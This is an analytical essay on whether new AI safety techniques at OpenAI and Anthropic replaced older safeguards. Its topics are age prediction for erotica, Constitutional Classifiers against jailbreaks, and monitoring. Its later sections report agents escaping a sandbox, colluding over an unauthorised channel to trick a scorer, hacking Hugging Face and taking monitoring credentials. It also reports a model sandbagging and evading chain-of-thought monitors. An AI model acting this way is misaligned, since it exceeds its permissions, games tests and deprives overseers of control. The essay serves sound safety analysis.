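OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision. Elon Musk's company xAI already offered sexualised chatbot companions, and some ChatGPT users had protested when OpenAI replaced a model they had grown attached to. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar", his example of a step that would increase growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors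 warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman later suggested erotic content would increase both growth and revenue. The new tools gave OpenAI a safety argument for the decision, but they can't fully explain it.

Altman denied that the plan was a retreat from safety measures and compared it to age limits for R-rated films. His argument depends on whether the new tools covered the same risks as the old restrictions.

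### How OpenAI measured its mental health improvements

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October but did not publish its main evidence until 27 October, two weeks after Altman's post. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the new version gave undesired responses 65% to 80% less often in conversations about mental health.

To measure this, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how the model should and should not respond to people in distress. It then estimated how often ChatGPT's answers in real use fell short of those guides, compared with the 15 August version. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

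| Kind of conversation | Estimated fall in undesired responses, real use | Fall found by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians found smaller improvements than OpenAI estimated from real use, but the two columns have different baselines, so they don't contradict each other. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The relevant conversations are so rare in real use that small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably, as OpenAI acknowledges.

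The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of 1,000 conversations, independently. The old model would score 0% and the new one about 90% on a test containing only the 100 conversations the old model failed, although neither model is better.

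All three methods found an improvement, so there probably was one. But OpenAI measured it before launching an erotic mode, which might have changed what people talked about and how attached they became. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Nobody had measured how much erotica would increase the number of conversations showing such signs. If undesired responses became 80% rarer in these conversations, a fivefold rise in the number of conversations would return the total number of undesired responses to its old level. With the clinicians' figure of 42%, a rise of about 70% would be enough.

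### How ChatGPT estimates age

The other tool was age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, three months after Altman's post and after the original date for erotica had passed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds that the system may also consider the general topics of conversation.

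When the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI applies the same limits when it is unsure of someone's age. Adults can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which tells OpenAI the result without passing on the image.

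Age prediction gave teenagers an additional safeguard. ChatGPT already gave extra protection to people who said they were under 18, and OpenAI could now also find some of those who had lied about their age. The same tool was also supposed to make it unnecessary to ban erotica for everyone, including adults.

### What a 12% error rate means

According to the Wall Street Journal, the system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays this figure and an estimate that about 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week. If all of them are under 18, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults at that rate.

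That figure may be too high. The error rate may have fallen since, and the 100 million may include some 18- and 19-year-olds. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users in general. Many of the misclassified teenagers would never ask for erotica, but if one in ten did, that would still be 1.2 million a week. OpenAI would need an error rate under 1% to bring the number of misclassified minors below one million.

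OpenAI answered that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both may be true, but an error rate normal for the industry can still be too high for a particular use. If the system only added protections for teenagers, it would still reach 88% of them with a 12% error rate. Once it also decided who could see erotica, the other 12% would lose a protection they already had.

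The old ban on erotica did not depend on recognising a user's age. To get around it, a teenager needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass the model's restrictions. In OpenAI's October tests, the model avoided disallowed content about 97% of the time when testers combined sexual requests with known jailbreaks. The ban was still imperfect, because a determined teenager could try many times. But under the new plan, a teenager whom the system mistook for an adult would not need a jailbreak.

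OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but it would then have wrongly restricted more adults. Suppose a service has 100 minors and 700 adults. At a lenient setting, it misses 12 minors and wrongly restricts 35 adults. At a stricter setting, it misses 3 minors but wrongly restricts 140 adults. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that even at the setting OpenAI used, some adults complained that ChatGPT had identified them as teenagers. OpenAI's policy of treating doubtful cases as under 18 reduces errors only when the system's estimate is uncertain, so it doesn't help when the system classifies a 16-year-old as an adult with high confidence.

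OpenAI could also add a second check by requiring identification from everyone who wants erotica. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults", which suggests proof of age, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI's approach relied on prediction rather than firm identity checks. If 5% of the 12 million misclassified minors could pass the second check with someone else's document, 600,000 would get through. The company would also have to ask millions of adults to give up some privacy.

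### The advisers' objections

OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI hours before Altman's October post. When it briefed them on the adult mode in January 2026, they unanimously objected, according to The Decoder. They warned that erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One adviser, citing people who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to proceed.

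Age prediction addresses only the objection about minors. Even a perfect age check would not stop adults from becoming dependent on the chatbot, and OpenAI employees had raised related concerns about compulsive use and chatbots displacing real relationships. The October update gave some protection against this, because OpenAI had trained the model to encourage contact with other people. But the same model would then have to take part in an intimate relationship while discouraging the user from relying on it.

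Neither tool was designed to solve a third problem, producing legal erotica without illegal material. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's engineers struggled to get models trained to avoid sexual content to write it reliably. When the engineers trained them on sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The October update had reduced failures on difficult tests involving sexual content and minors from 9.4% to 4.1%, but those tests predated the adult mode and did not measure how a model trained to write erotica would perform.

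The old restriction had reduced all three risks at once, so OpenAI's case for lifting it required several tools to work together. Good results for one tool could not make up for weaknesses in another.

### Delays and shelving

OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, telling reporters it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. Its spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

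Later that month, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Some employees had questioned whether the product fitted the company's mission, and investors thought it put OpenAI's reputation at risk for too little money. The company was also cutting other side projects, including its video app Sora.

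It is unclear how much the age check's weaknesses contributed to the decision. A better check would have removed one of the main objections, but not the concerns about dependence or the investors' doubts about profit. The decision shows that OpenAI did not, in the end, treat its new tools as sufficient for erotica, although Altman had announced the plan before age prediction was in use. Climate policymakers who approved coal plants because they expected carbon capture later could not reverse their decision as easily.

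A Crítica reported that the restriction on erotica was still in force in September 2026 and that age prediction was still in use. In August, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens for every under-18 user it could detect, with no romantic language and no suggestion that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI had presented age prediction partly as a way to loosen its rules, but so far it had mostly made them stricter for teenagers.

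### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's best-known filter also relies on a model's judgement, but it examines conversations instead of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be much less useful.

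The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list might permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many example conversations of both kinds, and the developers translate, reword and disguise them to add variety. They train the classifiers on these examples and a large collection of harmless ones. To cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new training data.

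In the first version, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it, updating its estimate after every token so that it can stop an answer halfway through. Sharma and colleagues describe the classifiers as layers that work alongside the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

The developers invited 405 people to try to break an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though participants did extract some harmful information. One attempt seemed to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A mistake elsewhere in the system could therefore have caused a good classifier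 to fail in use.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts. It refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On real traffic to Claude, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The long human test used the prototype, while the 95% figure comes from the later version, so neither result necessarily applies to the other version.

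### A better and cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or make the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would not recognise it as harmful. Such tricks tend to make the model less capable. In one test, one attack reduced its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference suggests attackers might find methods that reduce accuracy less.

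The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate was less than half the old one, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in five chance of two or fewer. A later version with two exchange classifiers had a similarly low rate over more queries, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

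The exchange classifier itself replaced another safeguard, the old output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues note that the two could work together for defence in depth, but they chose the simpler arrangement of using the exchange classifier alone. Before recommending the change, they tested the old and new arrangements against human attackers, which is stronger evidence than Meta published for its automated risk reviews. The comparison can't show how much more the two classifiers would have stopped together.

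The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier first, which sends only suspicious conversations to a more accurate one. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. No single jailbreak from the paid testing programme got fully detailed answers to all the target questions, but experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks.

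The final version uses linear probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes. They need almost no extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. They also detect different things from a separate classifier, so the second stage combines the two.

| Measure | First practical version (2025) | Latest version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
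| Added computing | 23.7% | Roughly 1%, by the estimate below |
| Human testing for universal jailbreaks | Over 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype, none found | Over 1,700 hours, none found |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system needs 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier. That classifier used 50% more than the old pair, so the final system needs about 27 times less than the pair did. If the old pair added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds a little under 1%. The flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests per million, may also include some harmful requests.

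These improvements weaken one motive for removing the filter, because it now costs little to run and rarely gets in the way of ordinary users. They also make it tempting to rely on the filter more, even though it covers only the subjects in its constitution, which in these tests were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A low jailbreak rate for those subjects doesn't measure the risk that the model will be stolen or take unintended actions.

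### What Anthropic required alongside the filter

Anthropic developed the classifiers partly to meet commitments in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need this level.

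The ASL-3 protections addressed both misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To limit misuse, Anthropic combined the classifiers with monitoring for jailbreaks, rewards for people who reported them, and a process for fixing weaknesses. To guard against theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls for the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

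The filter therefore supplemented other requirements. As in the earlier example of misuse and theft, it gave Anthropic no reason to spend less on security.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it activated ASL-3 and had to meet that standard. The amended policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, including employees who had, or could request, access to systems handling the model weights. The timing suggests that the coming launch played a part, but it doesn't establish the reason. Anthropic may also have concluded that protecting against trusted employees was too demanding for this level of risk.

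Better classifiers would have been a poor reason for the change, since they don't stop an employee from copying the weights. The narrowing is therefore evidence that Anthropic weakened one requirement while adding others, but not that the filter replaced the weakened requirement.

### The pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause described earlier and made a pause depend on whether the company had a significant lead over competitors. Semafor gave the reason in its headline as "to avoid slowing development". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would continue and set the pace.

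Competition explains Anthropic's decision to abandon its old pledge much better than overconfidence in the classifiers does. The new condition depends on the position of Anthropic's rivals. If the classifiers had been the reason for the change, one would expect the condition to depend on how well they worked. The old pledge required a pause only when safeguards were inadequate, so an effective filter would have made it easier to keep. A company confident of having adequate safeguards in time would have had little to gain by abandoning it.

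Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out Anthropic's plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. These documents can help outsiders judge the company, but they are not techniques for making a model safer. They also don't replace a pause, because a report that safeguards are inadequate prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company might achieve little if a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later. But, as with marginal risk, every company close to its rivals can make the same argument. It also holds only if a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down.

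A more accurate age check would have strengthened OpenAI's case for allowing erotica, although it would not have settled the concerns about dependence. Anthropic's two decisions were different, because a better classifier would not have removed the need for ASL-3 security or given the company a new reason to drop its pledge. Counting all three as cases of a technique replacing broader safeguards would exaggerate how often this happens.

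The new policy still allowed pauses, and Anthropic did pause later in 2026. But when a competitor is close behind, the company now decides for itself whether to pause, and outsiders can no longer hold it to its earlier promise.

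## Isolation and monitoring in internal model tests

When developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, they rely heavily on an isolated sandbox to keep it away from real systems. The sandbox lets them switch off other safeguards to see how much the model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing hacking ability this way when its models left the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

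The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which did most of the damage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked in order to trick it. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

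### Which safeguards were on

In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The company had switched off the classifiers that block risky hacking in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Several other safeguards were missing. The last column of the table draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and includes results from tests the company ran afterwards.

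| Safeguard | During the July tests | What happened, or what OpenAI's later tests suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | On | Failed |
| Security alerts about unusual network and account activity | On | Alerted staff on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | Off | Would have flagged the models' work on the test as unsafe |
| Instructions and software built around the released product | Not used | Can make attempts to compromise outside systems over 100 times rarer |
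| Automated review of risky actions | Not used | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not used | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter blocks hacking. The product's usual instructions might also have lowered the model's score. But a monitor that only reads the model's work and alerts staff would not have changed the score, so the need to measure capability doesn't explain why there was none. The risk that text about hacking might trigger false alarms is a reason to adjust the monitor for the test rather than leave it off.

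### Warnings before the breach

By late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. About a week later, the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again.

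OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier incident with a different internal model, which was built to work alone for long periods. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox, then posted its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on the same step. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish, and restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. The company therefore probably knew before the breach that a persistent model could get out of a sandbox.

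OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should have" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day. The company explained that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message channel or understand its significance.

These warnings weaken the claim that a monitor would have prevented the breach. OpenAI later replayed the activity through its expanded monitoring system, which would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But staff had also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. If a monitor detects 95% of escapes and staff stop the run after half of its alerts,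 they stop 47.5% of escapes. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 50%, whereas acting on 90% of the original monitor's alerts would raise it to 85.5%.

The replay may also overstate how well the monitor works. OpenAI says it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident.

### Why there was no monitor

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its most advanced models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools" (inference means running an existing model). On this reading, OpenAI misjudged which work was riskiest.

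The other reading is that OpenAI trusted isolation in place of monitoring. In its statement of 21 July, the company said it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it had described a day earlier, including the new monitor for long-running models, because the test was about hacking. After agents took over an internal service in early July, the fixes OpenAI lists were all to isolation and access, and the evaluations resumed without the reasoning monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone", though a conclusion reached in hindsight doesn't establish what anyone thought in June.

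There is evidence against this reading too. OpenAI had kept its monitoring and invested in more. It also listed monitoring, access controls and limits on outgoing traffic as parts of defence in depth in a general description of its cybersecurity policy. However, that describes the company's overall approach, and OpenAI did not apply all of it to the July tests.

The two readings overlap, because trust in a sandbox's isolation affects which work looks risky. OpenAI ranked work as high-risk partly based on whether it gave a capable model access to sensitive systems and networks. A sandboxed test seems to give no such access, but that is true only while the sandbox contains the model.

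Suppose coding agents with direct access to company systems do something dangerous in one session out of 10,000. In a hacking test, agents try to escape in one session out of ten, and the developer believes the sandbox fails against one attempt in 10,000. The developer would then expect an escape in one session out of 100,000, so it makes sense to monitor the coding agents first. But if the sandbox actually fails against one attempt in 100, agents escape in one session out of 1,000, which is ten times the rate of dangerous actions by the coding agents. A developer that overrates its isolation can therefore leave the more dangerous work unmonitored even when it follows its own risk ranking.

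Records from before the incident could settle how far each explanation is right. If the documents approving the tests show that monitoring was left out because of the sandbox, that would be substitution. If they instead show a plan to extend monitoring as computing power became available, with these tests lower on the list for other reasons, OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing. Isolated runs could also be compared with non-isolated runs of equally capable models on similar tasks. If only the isolated runs lacked monitors, isolation was probably the reason. It would also help to know whether anyone proposed monitoring between the outage and the restart on 7 July, and what answer they got.

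No outsider has published such evidence. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than 1,000 transcripts, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, with broad access to models and training data. Investigators would also need the company's decision records to answer this question. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, which might reveal some of those records. European regulators may learn less. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and the main model in this incident was never on the market.

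The public record shows that these tests had to rely mainly on isolation for safety. It does not establish that anyone decided against monitoring because of the sandbox. If someone did, the sandbox replaced monitoring, even though no safeguard was visibly removed.

### More safeguards, at a known price

After the incident, OpenAI strengthened several safeguards at once. It stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer.

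OpenAI redesigned its isolation so that it did not depend on any single sandbox, network control or supporting service. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network limits around the sandbox and an independent layer around the wider cluster. By November, the company's policy was to train its most advanced models without live internet access and to have its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation.

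It also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI released in September, the rule covers all tool use. Small detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to AI reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and actions, and the most serious cases go to staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work, whereas in June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

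OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the figure by treating it as a fifth of a whole computing cluster. If a company monitors work that uses 40 of every 100 units of its computing, monitoring adds 8 units. The percentage also varies considerably between kinds of work, and it doesn't account for delays to research. Anthropic reduced the computing its filter needs partly by starting with detectors that use little computing. OpenAI's monitor already does this, so it may have less room for a similar reduction.

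Finally, OpenAI began applying alignment training at more stages, including pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Later training now rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible. This addresses one cause of the incident, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message channel were among the 22% of tasks that no model had solved.

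In the spending model described earlier, a developer that discovers its main safeguard is less reliable than it thought spends more on the others. OpenAI did so at considerable expense, but only after a breach. It could have learned much the same thing from the warnings in May and June, at less expense.

In September, soon after the new safeguards were introduced, a model in training reached the live internet again. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This incident is better evidence for the monitor than the replay, because OpenAI did not know in advance what the model would do. It was also another failure of isolation, which shows why monitoring was worth having as a second layer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in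 October a gap in enforcing monitoring on work that its own agents launch and said it would require a monitoring safety case for every category of work.

### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Much of the new monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that when a task is hard enough, the model needs the written steps to solve it, so a monitor that reads them can find signs of an intention to misbehave. The agents in the July incident wrote very openly about their deception, which probably helped the monitors in the replay. The replay is therefore weaker evidence of how well the monitors would work on a model that writes down less.

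Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". The paper's co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The opportunity is fragile because changes in training can alter what a model writes, and new designs may let it do more of its reasoning internally. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that robust safety cases based on this monitoring would need significant technical advances. Among other things, developers would have to establish which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

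OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. It also stressed that these results came largely from tests that told Astra to evade monitors, so they show what it can do rather than how often it would do so unprompted.

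OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks. Fewer flags can mean better behaviour or a monitor that misses more. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. Other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags alone can't show how much.

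Alignment training can make monitoring worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating words but keep the behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) addresses this danger in a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide.

OpenAI describes alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". This is a sensible position for a released model, and OpenAI does not claim that alignment alone is enough. But it wrote in November that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, because alignment is less certain at that stage. The July and September incidents both happened before release, when monitoring is one of the two main defences.

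The failure of one defence can also cause the other to fail. During the July incident, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If a model escaped its sandbox and then used such credentials to switch off monitoring, this would be a cascading failure rather than a common-cause failure, because the escape would have made it possible to disable monitoring.

The trend since September has been unfavourable. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. They base this forecast on how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes, both of which are imperfect indicators. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety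 documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Monitoring models' actions and internal activity gives OpenAI some protection if their written reasoning becomes less useful, but outside researchers want the company to do more. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the 2025 warning, urged it to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability because other developers might adopt designs that are even harder to read.

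The most dangerous mistake would be to loosen isolation because monitoring has worked well so far. Suppose a sandbox stops 99% of escape attempts and a monitor catches 90% of the rest, so that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. If a new model is harder to read and the monitor catches only half of its escapes, 5 in 1,000 succeed unnoticed. If the developer has also given the model open internet access because the monitor worked well on older models, and the sandbox therefore no longer stops any attempts, the number rises to 500 in 1,000. OpenAI has so far cut its training systems off from the live internet while expanding monitoring.

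## How to tell replacement from addition

A technique can replace another safeguard without making anyone less safe, as when AI took over part of the second radiologist's work in the MASAI trial. A developer can weaken a safeguard for reasons that have little to do with any technique, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. An outsider therefore has to determine, in each case, whether a technique replaced a safeguard and whether that raised the risk.

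The order of events, the developer's stated reason for the change and the resources left for other safeguards help show whether replacement happened. Four other indicators help assess the risk: which routes to failure the technique covers, whether the developer tested it before cutting the old safeguard, whether the old and new safeguards fail in different cases, and whether safety would hold if the technique failed. A stated condition for bringing the old safeguard back helps with both questions.

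### Signs that replacement happened

The easiest indicator to check is usually whether the technique came before the cut, because policy versions, release notes and job announcements carry dates. The relevant date for the technique is when the developer began to count on it, which may be long before it works. Altman, for example, announced looser rules for ChatGPT three months before age prediction was in use. Order is weak evidence by itself, because a company that changes its products every few weeks will have adopted something shortly before almost any cut.

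The next thing to check is the developer's stated reason. Memos and interviews may show that managers thought the technique made the old safeguard unnecessary. A memo written before the decision is stronger evidence than a statement issued after an accident, when the company has a reputation to protect. Stated reasons can overstate or understate the technique's role. A company that dropped a safeguard to save money may credit its new software because that sounds better, and one that trusted its software too much may later blame a tight schedule. If the developer never built the other safeguard, it may not have given a reason.

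Staff numbers, computing power and testing time show what a developer did, regardless of what it said. The figures must cover only the safeguards other than the new technique. Suppose a company spends 100 units on safety, including 20 on a filter, and a year later spends 130, including 70 on the filter. It can truthfully announce a 30% increase, although spending on everything else has fallen from 80 to 60. A fall in spending can also mislead, because safeguards get cheaper. Anthropic's filter now needs a small fraction of the computing power it once did, with no cut in protection. Hours of testing and the share of model runs under monitoring are useful here because they measure the work instead of its price.

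### Signs that it raised the risk

A developer can see which failure routes the technique covers by listing everything the old safeguard caught and marking what the new one also catches. The developer has lost a protection against anything left unmarked. This method's weakness is that the list may be incomplete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, points out that it is still unclear which hazardous events the developer of an advanced model should identify. Human reviewers sometimes notice problems that nobody had thought to list, and the comparison leaves out this benefit.

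A developer can test a replacement by running the old and new arrangements on the same cases before it removes any safeguard. OpenAI ran a related test when it added monitoring for a long-running model that had got around its sandbox. Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which it had misbehaved, with the new monitoring in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The test was worth doing, but it used failures OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI itself judged how serious the misses were. Tests can also make a technique look better than it is if the old safeguard stays in place, as it did in some of the early railway trials.

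How much protection a developer loses by removing one of two safeguards depends on whether they fail in different cases. The developer can check by counting the test cases that get past both, but this takes many test cases. Suppose each safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests, and none of 10,000 harmful test requests gets past both. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, three times what it would be if the failures were independent. The developer also has to run this test while the old safeguard is still in place.

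The remaining question about risk is what would happen if the technique failed completely, which drills and real failures can show. When a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation in September 2026, monitoring caught it within minutes, and the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But one success doesn't establish how reliable the monitoring is, because a monitor that works only half the time still has a 50% chance of passing its first real test.

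A backup can also be in place but not work. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI as a safety transparency lead, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. In November, OpenAI described a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It runs from the shared infrastructure, so it doesn't rely on each research project building its own off switch.

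### A way back

If a developer states what would bring an old safeguard back, it has acknowledged that the safeguard was removed or reduced. Such a condition also limits the harm if the replacement turns out badly. The US railway waiver includes one, with numerical limits and a deadline of the following week.

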